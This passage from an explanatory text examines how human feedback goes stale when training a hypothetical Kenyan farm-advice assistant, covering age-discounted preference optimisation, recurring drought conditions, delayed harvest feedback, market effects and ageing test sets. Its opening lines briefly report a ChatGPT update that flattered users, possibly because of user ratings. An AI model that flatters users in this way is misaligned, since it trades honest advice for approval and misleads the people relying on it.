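OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and gave no experimental results that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. The ratings are a plausible cause, but nobody outside the company can tell how much they contributed.

A farm service would have found the fault harder to notice, because farmers can't spot a wrong planting date as readily as ChatGPT's users can spot flattery. The service would have to rely on its agronomists' reviews during a staged release. It would also have to record which farmers received advice from the withdrawn version, so it could call them back while they still had time to replant.

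## How feedback goes out of date

The agronomist was right on 26 October when she wrote that the bean farmer in Embu should wait. By 16 November the rain had eased, and the farmer would have lost her crop by following the same advice. The agronomist's judgement had become stale feedback, which is feedback that was right when given but is wrong under present conditions. A service that stores thousands of such judgements and keeps training on them can teach its assistant to give advice suited to past seasons.

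### Stale, mistaken or no longer wanted

A stale judgement differs from a mistaken one because it was right when the reviewer gave it, and it may be right again if the same conditions return, such as in the next wet October. Feedback can also go out of date when the facts stay the same but the user wants something else. For example, a farmer who asked last year for the highest-yielding maize may now want one with plenty of leaves for her goats.

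*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that serves drinks. On the first day, it learns that Kate likes Coke. On the second, it brings her Coke when she is sleepy, and she explains that she prefers tea then. On the third, it brings tea, but she now prefers coffee. The second day's correction only adds a condition to what the assistant knew, while the third day's replaces part of it.

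When an old judgement no longer holds, a reviewer can check it against the conditions recorded with it. If she still agrees with it for those conditions, the judgement is stale. Otherwise, either it was mistaken or her standards have changed.

Feedback can also go out of date because the assistant has changed. According to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the reward model used in RLHF becomes less accurate as the assistant's new answers differ more from the ones people judged. Even many more judgements of the old answers may not fix this. The remedy is to have reviewers judge answers from the current version.

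### How often people change their minds anyway

Some reversals are just noise. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people to choose which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 such choices, and the same six came up twice in every session. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, within about two weeks, answers to a repeated choice changed 6–20% of the time on average. Answers were least stable when the two patients were hard to compare.

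Nothing about the patients had changed between sessions. Some participants seemed to have simplified their reasoning to consider fewer factors, while others' choices varied more or less at random. Models made more errors when trained on participants whose choices were unstable, and those errors grew with time. The participants were members of the public making moral choices, so agronomists judging planting dates may be more consistent, but any group will probably reverse some of its judgments even when conditions stay the same.

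A farm service can estimate how often reviewers reverse their own judgements when conditions haven't changed by using the pesticide answers it repeats to check their standards. Suppose an agronomist regrades 100 old pesticide answers and reverses eight of her judgements, then regrades 100 old planting answers and reverses 45. The eight reversals suggest how inconsistent she normally is, so most of the other 37 planting reversals probably reflect the season. The comparison isn't exact, because planting dates may be harder to judge than doses, and harder questions produce more reversals.

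Reviewers' standards can also drift together. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists calibration tasks and periodic audits as remedies. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) avoids the problem by comparing only scores given at almost the same time. People rate a program continuously as they watch it act, and the method forms all 45 possible pairs from ten ratings in a five-second window. It ignores differences smaller than 5% of the rating scale. A farm service could compare scores from the same reviewer in the same week, which would correct for slow changes in her strictness but not for a storm midweek.

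### Why pooled judgements hide a change

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, point out that ordinary preference training treats a change in preferences over time as label noise, meaning random errors in the judgements. Suppose reviewers compare "plant now" with "wait" ten times a day for 100 days. They always prefer "plant now" for the first 80 days, then always "wait" after the weather changes. The pooled data contain 800 judgements for planting and 200 for waiting.

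If the records contain no dates or weather, the training data is the same as it would be if the season had never changed and reviewers had picked the wrong answer one time in five. The preference loss is lowest when the model gives "wait" a 20% chance of being the better answer, so the model learns to say "plant now", although every judgement from the past 20 days favours waiting. Cleaning the data by removing judgements that disagree with the majority would make this worse, because it would remove the only current ones.

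### Discounting judgements by age

Son and colleagues' remedy is non-stationary direct preference optimisation (NS-DPO), which they first released in 2024. They let the hidden reward of an answer depend on time, so the chance that a reviewer prefers one answer to another can differ between October and November. They then multiply each pair's contribution to the DPO loss by a weight that shrinks with age:

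weight = γ^(T − t − 1)

Here T is the present time step, t is the step at which the reviewer made the judgement, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. If steps are days, a judgement made yesterday has a weight of 1, one made two days ago has a weight of γ, and one made three days ago has a weight of γ². When γ = 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

The researchers proved a limit on the method's regret, which is the gap in average reward between the best possible model for the present and the trained one. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the limit is

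d × √B ÷ n^(1/4),

where d is the number of features that describe an answer, n is the number of judgements and B is the largest total amount by which the true preferences may have moved. Halving the limit takes 16 times as many judgements. Methods that assume fixed preferences have a limit that falls with n^(1/2), so they need only four times as many, but their proof doesn't apply when preferences change.

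The proof depends on several assumptions that a farm service would struggle to meet.

- The model scores answers by a weighted sum of fixed features, whereas real fine-tuning changes a whole language model.
- The team knows B in advance and uses it to set γ. Nobody knows in January how far the right advice will move by June.
- The model that wrote the answers produces a wide enough variety of them.
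- Every time step contributes at least a minimum number of judgements. Outside the planting season, a service may go for weeks without reviewing a single answer about when to plant beans.

### What the experiments tested

Son and colleagues' first experiment used a small artificial problem with 100 time steps. The true preferences stayed fixed for 33 steps, changed gradually over the next 33, then stayed fixed again. NS-DPO ranked more than 80% of new pairs correctly with any discount from 0.5 to 0.97. A method that kept only the latest 33 steps of data ended up about as accurate but learned more slowly. Longer windows did worse because they included conflicting judgements.

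The other experiments used Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on real questions with simulated changes in preferences. In one set, the preferred answers to survey questions on world affairs shifted gradually from American opinion to German, Japanese or Brazilian opinion. NS-DPO ranked more than 60% of the test pairs correctly, compared with about 55% for ordinary methods and 50% for guessing. In another set, the preferences switched abruptly from one automatic judge's to another's. When the switch was recent and reversed most of the preferences, NS-DPO led by as much as 20 percentage points. When little or nothing had changed, it did as well as ordinary DPO.

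These scores measure which of two given answers the model ranks higher, not the quality of the answers it writes. In one group of tests, the researchers also calculated the discount from the date of the change. A change at step 81 of 100 gave a discount of 0.76, and one at step 51 gave 0.91. A farm service might do something similar with rainfall records, but it would often learn the date of the change only weeks later.

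Adding dates to the training examples may not solve the problem. Son and colleagues added the time step to each prompt while weighting all the examples equally, and it made no meaningful difference. The number alone probably gave the model no basis for predicting that step 101 would resemble step 95 more than step 20. A description of the weather would provide one, but the experiment didn't include it.

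### The cost of a short memory

With a daily discount of 0.98, a judgement's weight halves in about 34 days (log 0.5 ÷ log 0.98). The weights 1 + 0.98 + 0.98² and so on add up to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.98), or 50, so even many years of stored reviews have no more total weight than 50 days of fresh feedback.

| Daily discount | Weight halves in | Total weight, in days of feedback | Weight left after three years |
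|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 7 days | 10 | Practically none |
| 0.95 | 14 days | 20 | Practically none |
| 0.98 | 34 days | 50 | 1 in 4 billion |
| 0.99 | 69 days | 100 | 1 in 60,000 |
| 0.999 | 693 days | 1,000 | 1 in 3 |

The halving time is also the delay before the assistant changes its advice. Suppose the right answer flips overnight and reviewers make the same number of judgements every day. After k days, the new judgements make up 1 − 0.98^k of the total weight, which passes one half on day 35. At the end of a three-week planting window they make up only 35%, so a model trained that day would still favour the old advice.

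A discount of 0.90 would bring the change within a week, but it would leave few judgements to learn from. The hypothetical service with 400 random reviews a day checks about 12 answers on planting beans, so a total weight of ten days equals about 120 judgements. If these were spread evenly across Kenya's 47 counties, each county would have fewer than three, and one careless reviewer could change the advice there.

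Even perfect discounting of older feedback only fits the model to the last day in the data. Son and colleagues note that users therefore talk to a model aligned with past preferences. If training and testing take three weeks, the newest judgement is three weeks old when the first farmer benefits from it.

### Later work on changing preferences

More recent methods no longer use a single rate of forgetting. *LifeAlign* (2025) condenses what a model learned from each round of preferences into a compact long-term memory, so that later rounds don't erase it. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey, describes the general method as the sum of a loss for current preferences, a penalty for departing from earlier approved behaviour, and an optional memory of past judgements. Like replay, the penalty can also preserve outdated advice.

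*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) describes a reward model that takes examples of current preferences as input and adapts to them without retraining. Choices alone didn't always show what people wanted, so the method also uses how long each person took to choose. The method did better than a fixed reward model in tests on artificial data and records of human decisions. The time an agronomist takes to choose may be less informative, because she might have stopped to look up the rainfall.

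*PEARL* (2026) covers changes that affect only some users, where forgetting everything learned earlier would harm the rest. This resembles the farm case, where rain fails in one district but not in the next. In most of the experiments, some users' preferences reverse all at once. In another, the preferences of 75% of users reverse over the first three rounds of training and stay reversed for the remaining seven. By the tenth round, PEARL scored 3.6 points higher than a method that always chose the option it currently rated best, because PEARL had tried more alternatives while preferences were changing.

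Trying alternatives does little harm when the worst result is a dull recommendation. On a farm, it would mean giving some people advice that the assistant considered second best. The PEARL experiments also leave out preferences that keep changing, on the grounds that real preferences settle after a transition. Farming conditions often don't settle, and some earlier conditions return.

### When the drought returns

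Three hundred careful judgements from a drought three years ago, discounted at 0.98, together weigh less than a millionth as much as one judgement from yesterday. Yet they may be the best guide the service has to a new drought. *Active Weighted Aging Ensemble for Drifted Data Stream Classification* (2021) calls such a return of earlier conditions recurring drift and describes it as typical of seasonal phenomena. Son and colleagues simulated only changes that didn't reverse, so their results can't show how discounting performs when old conditions return.

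The alternative is to weight judgements by how closely their conditions resemble today's. Suppose the service records the past month's rainfall as a percentage of normal and gives each judgement a weight of e^(−difference ÷ 20), where the difference is the number of percentage points between rainfall at the time of the judgement and rainfall now. Rainfall is now 40% of normal. It was 45% when reviewers made the old drought judgements and 100% a month ago.

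| Weighting | Drought judgement, three years old | Ordinary judgement, one month old |
|---|---|---|
| Age only, discount 0.98 | 1 in 4 billion | 0.55 |
| Conditions only | 0.78 | 0.05 |
| Conditions and age, discount 0.999 | 0.26 | 0.05 |

The last row is the product of the two weights. Even drought advice should count somewhat less as it ages, because shops stop selling seed varieties and governments ban pesticides. With the slower discount, the old drought judgement still counts more than five times as much as last month's.

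Most tests of this idea use classifiers, which are programs that sort items into classes, rather than language assistants. *Handling Concept Drift via Model Reuse* (2018) describes a method that keeps earlier models and gives the most weight to those that best fit current data. On email and spam collections in which earlier patterns disappeared and returned, the method clearly beat general methods for handling change and did at least as well as methods designed for returning patterns. *Recurring Concept Meta-learning for Evolving Data Streams* (2019) describes keeping a classifier from a wet period and using it again after a dry one. As a precaution, its method also trains a new classifier after each change and keeps whichever of the two is more accurate.

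*Recall or Relearn?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test. It used a tabular foundation model, which predicts the class of a new table row from labelled example rows and needs no retraining. In simulated data where an earlier rule came back, a model that kept only the latest examples was right 17–51% of the time just after the return. With stored examples of the returning rule, it was right at least 99% of the time. But a model that discarded its examples and started again whenever it detected a change was already right 81–88% of the time.

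Whether old examples are worth keeping depends on how long the rule takes to relearn. Some of the rules needed 50 examples and others more than 1,000. At 12 reviews a day, a farm service would collect 50 in about four days and 1,000 in twelve weeks. It could relearn "wait for the rain" quickly, but would take much longer to relearn which varieties suit each soil in a drought.

Wu and colleagues' method averaged 83.8% accuracy on 29 streams of real data, such as electricity prices and insect sensors, compared with 83.3% for keeping only the latest 1,000 examples. It did better on 24 of the streams. Keeping the latest 3,000 examples beat one version of the method on 21 streams, but that version had a higher average because it was much more accurate on a few streams with sharp changes. Recalling old examples evidently helps most when conditions change abruptly and later return to what they were.

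Reusing stored examples can lower accuracy when a store mixes examples from different conditions. On eight simulated streams, stored examples raised accuracy by 3.1 points over starting again when each store held a single rule. When the researchers shifted the boundaries so that stores mixed two rules, accuracy was 3.7 points lower than starting again. A folder labelled "drought 2026" could lower accuracy in the same way if it also contained judgements from the wet weeks before the drought. The method also keeps no more than 12 stores and discards the one that has gone unused the longest, which for a farm service would often be the drought store.

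Wu and colleagues measure similarity by how well each store predicts the latest batch of labelled examples, rather than by the weather. They give each store a weight proportional to e^(−10 × its loss). Suppose the old drought judgements agree with 18 of the latest 20 reviews and last month's agree with five. If the loss is the share of disagreements, the drought judgements receive more than 99% of the weight. This approach can find a resemblance nobody thought to measure, but it can't start until there are new reviews, whereas a rain gauge works from the first day.

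Another problem is circular, as *A Probabilistic Framework for Adapting to Changing and Recurring Concepts* (2024) explains. To recall the right experience, a program needs an accurate description of the conditions it belongs to, but it can build that description only from experiences that are already grouped correctly. In farming, weather records partly solve this problem, but they don't show which measurements matter. Two seasons with the same rainfall can differ in heat, pests or when the dry spell came.

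The evidence for the two kinds of weighting is hard to compare. Researchers have tested weighting by age on language models, using simulated changes that went one way, whereas their tests of recall used conditions that return but much simpler programs. Neither set of experiments included a farm assistant used through two droughts. Given how much weight each method gives a three-year-old judgement, weighting by conditions seems better for advice that depends on the weather, and slow discounting by age seems better for advice about prices, products and rules.

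### Drought advice in a normal year

The opposite error begins when the rain returns. Suppose reviewers mark quick-maturing varieties as the better choice throughout a 120-day drought. In an ordinary season, these varieties often yield less than slower ones. If the service multiplies each review's weight by 0.98 every day and the number of reviews per day stays constant, reviews from the drought make up more than half of the total weight for the first 29 days of normal weather.

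The number of reviews won't stay constant, though, because a service is likely to bring in extra agronomists during a crisis and send them home afterwards. If they made three times as many judgements a day during the drought, those judgements would dominate for about 64 days after it ended, long enough to spoil a whole planting season. Giving every week the same total weight, however many reviews it contains, would remove this effect but would make quiet weeks noisy.

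Users' complaints will be slow to reveal the problem. A farmer whose seed dies in dry soil knows that something went wrong, but one who harvests eight bags instead of ten because she planted a drought variety in a good year may be satisfied. The team should therefore run a separate round of reviews when a shock ends, and it can schedule that round by the rainfall instead of waiting for flags.

### Ratings come in minutes and harvests in months

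A farmer can rate an assistant's suggested planting date as soon as she receives it, but she won't know how the beans did until about three months later. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, tested a way to collect both immediate and later feedback from users of general chatbots. Their browser extension, BITE, prompts users for ratings after conversations about topics such as travel or shopping. After a related event, such as an email confirming a booking, it prompts them to say whether they would now rate the conversation differently.

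Eight people used the extension for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, 71 of which were rated a second time. The two ratings differed most on trust and relevance, and when trust changed, it usually fell. Participants attributed this to checking other sources and reconsidering their options, not to the passage of time.

Trust was one of six qualities that users rated, and its result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). If nothing had changed and the six tests were independent, there would be a 26% chance of at least one result below 0.05. Gebreegziabher and colleagues call their findings exploratory, and note that a related event doesn't prove the user followed the advice. The design would still suit farming well. The first good rain in a district could trigger a call to everyone the assistant had told to wait for rain.

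Liang and colleagues give a theoretical reason to collect feedback after an assistant acts. Suppose a user's preferences change a few times and her instructions never sound ambiguous. An assistant that gets no feedback after acting can't detect the changes, so its mistakes increase in proportion to the number of requests. If it corrects itself after the first error following each change, it makes at most one mistake per change. Being able to ask the user questions beforehand doesn't help, because the assistant is confident and has no reason to ask.

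The proof assumes that the user sees the result and supplies the right answer before her next request. Neither part of that assumption holds in farming. If a wrong planting date is discovered only at harvest, 90 days later, and 300 farmers ask each day, up to 27,000 farmers could receive the wrong date before the first harvest. A reviewer who catches the error in the first week is therefore far more useful than a perfect record of yields that arrives after the harvest.

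A poor harvest also doesn't prove that the advice was bad. Suppose a team is 90% sure that a recommended planting date was sound. Suppose also that a sound date leads to a poor harvest 20% of the time, because rain can fail after any forecast, and an unsound date does so 70% of the time. After one poor harvest, the chance that the advice was sound is (0.9 × 0.2) ÷ (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7), or 72%. If the team deleted the advice on this evidence, it would probably be deleting good advice.

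More harvests provide useful evidence only if they are independent. A trial would normally need about 80 farmers in each group to distinguish advice that succeeds 80% of the time from advice that succeeds 60% of the time. But if the farmers are neighbours, they get the same rain, so their results may be little more than one observation of one season. The service should therefore store the forecast and other facts available when the assistant gave the advice. A reviewer can then judge whether the advice was reasonable at the time, and use harvests from several seasons to check whether the forecasts were reasonable.

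Discounting older feedback also works badly when reports are delayed. If the team dates each harvest report by the day of the advice, a report that arrives after 90 days enters the training data with a weight of 0.98^90, or 0.16, while yesterday's thumbs-up has a weight of 1. If the team uses the day of the report instead, it treats information about October's weather as though it described January's. Weighting feedback by conditions avoids having to choose between the two dates.

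### Advice that moves the market

An assistant with enough users can make its own advice wrong. Suppose each plot of maize earns $80, while a plot of beans earns $120 minus $1 for every percentage point of farmers who grow them. If the assistant recommends maize, 20% of farmers grow beans anyway and earn $100 per plot, so beans would have been the better advice. If it recommends beans to everyone, another 30% of farmers switch to them, raising the share to 50%, and a plot of beans then earns $70, which is less than maize.

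| Share growing beans | A bean plot earns | A maize plot earns | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $100 | $80 | $84 |
| 40% | $80 | $80 | $80 |
| 50% | $70 | $80 | $75 |

In the first year's records, beans earn $20 a plot more than maize. The team trains the assistant to recommend beans, and at the next harvest beans earn $10 a plot less than maize. The team retrains the assistant on that harvest, so it recommends maize, and beans become profitable again. Each update fits the previous year's data but is wrong for the year farmers use it. Discounting old judgements would make this worse, because it puts more weight on last year.

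Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues named such problems in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that result from its own use, so retraining would leave it unchanged. They proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the loss is suitably smooth and curved. In the bean market, the response is too strong, and no single recommendation for everybody is stable.

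The assistant could instead recommend beans to two-thirds of its users. Then 40% of farmers would grow them, both crops would earn $80 and nobody would have a reason to switch. This outcome is stable but not the best, a distinction Perdomo and colleagues also draw. Average income is highest, at $84, when the assistant recommends maize to everyone and only 20% grow beans. That outcome favours the farmers who ignore the advice, and buyers pay more for beans.

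How much an assistant's advice affects a market depends on the share of farmers there who use it. A few hundred users won't change a crop's price, but the users of an assistant as widely used as Maharashtra's MahaVISTAAR might. If a large share of the state's soybean growers switched to pigeon pea in the same two weeks, the price of pigeon pea might fall before harvest and the seed might sell out within days. A service can watch for this by counting how many users in each market have received the same recommendation. It can also tell farmers when a price is from last season.

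### Test sets age as well

Golden answers help catch bad updates to an assistant, but when they go out of date they can also cause good updates to be rejected. Suppose a test contains 500 golden questions, 40 of which depend on the rains, and the old version gets 450 right, including all 40. The team then corrects the planting advice for a drought. The new version answers all 40 correctly for the season, but the test still uses the old answers and marks them wrong, so the score falls from 90% to 82%. A rule that forbids releases with lower scores would keep the outdated assistant in use.

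Both the questions and the answers in a test go out of date. A test written before the drought may contain nothing about fodder or replanting, so an assistant could fail on a fifth of the requests it now receives and still score 90%.

| Precaution | What it repairs | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| An expiry date on each golden answer | Answers whose end is predictable, such as a planting window | A storm that makes the answer wrong before it expires |
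| A new review each season | Slow changes in varieties, pests and approved products | Anything that changes in mid-season |
| A permanent set of shock questions | Loss of drought or flood advice during ordinary years | Shocks unlike any in the set |

Reviewing all 500 answers at six minutes each would take 50 hours a season. If the team has marked the 40 that depend on rain, reviewing only those takes four hours, which is short enough to repeat whenever the forecast changes sharply. When an answer expires before anyone has reviewed it, the team should leave it out of the score. The team should also count these omissions, because otherwise the test could shrink to answers that stay current, such as pesticide doses, without anybody noticing.

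A permanent shock set should run before every release, even in good years, because an update in a wet March can erase drought advice that nobody will need until the following year. Each question should include the conditions, because "When should I plant?" has no right answer without them. It also helps to write the questions in pairs that differ only in the weather, and to give credit only if the assistant gets both right. An assistant that always answered "wait" would get half of the individual questions right but none of the pairs.

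A test set like this is usually small, so its scores are rough. If an assistant gets 45 of 50 drought questions right, its true accuracy on similar questions could be from about 78% to 97%. The score also becomes less informative each time the team edits the assistant to pass the same questions, so the team should hold some back until the final check. The drought answers also need their own seasonal review, because a crop variety that helped farmers three years ago may no longer be on sale.

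A set built from past seasons can't include a season more extreme than all of them. The team can ask agronomists to write and answer questions about conditions they haven't seen, but those answers rest on reasoning instead of experience, and the team should label them that way. The best time to replace them is during the next extreme season, while reviewers can still record what the farmers asked, what the weather was doing and what the agronomists didn't yet know.
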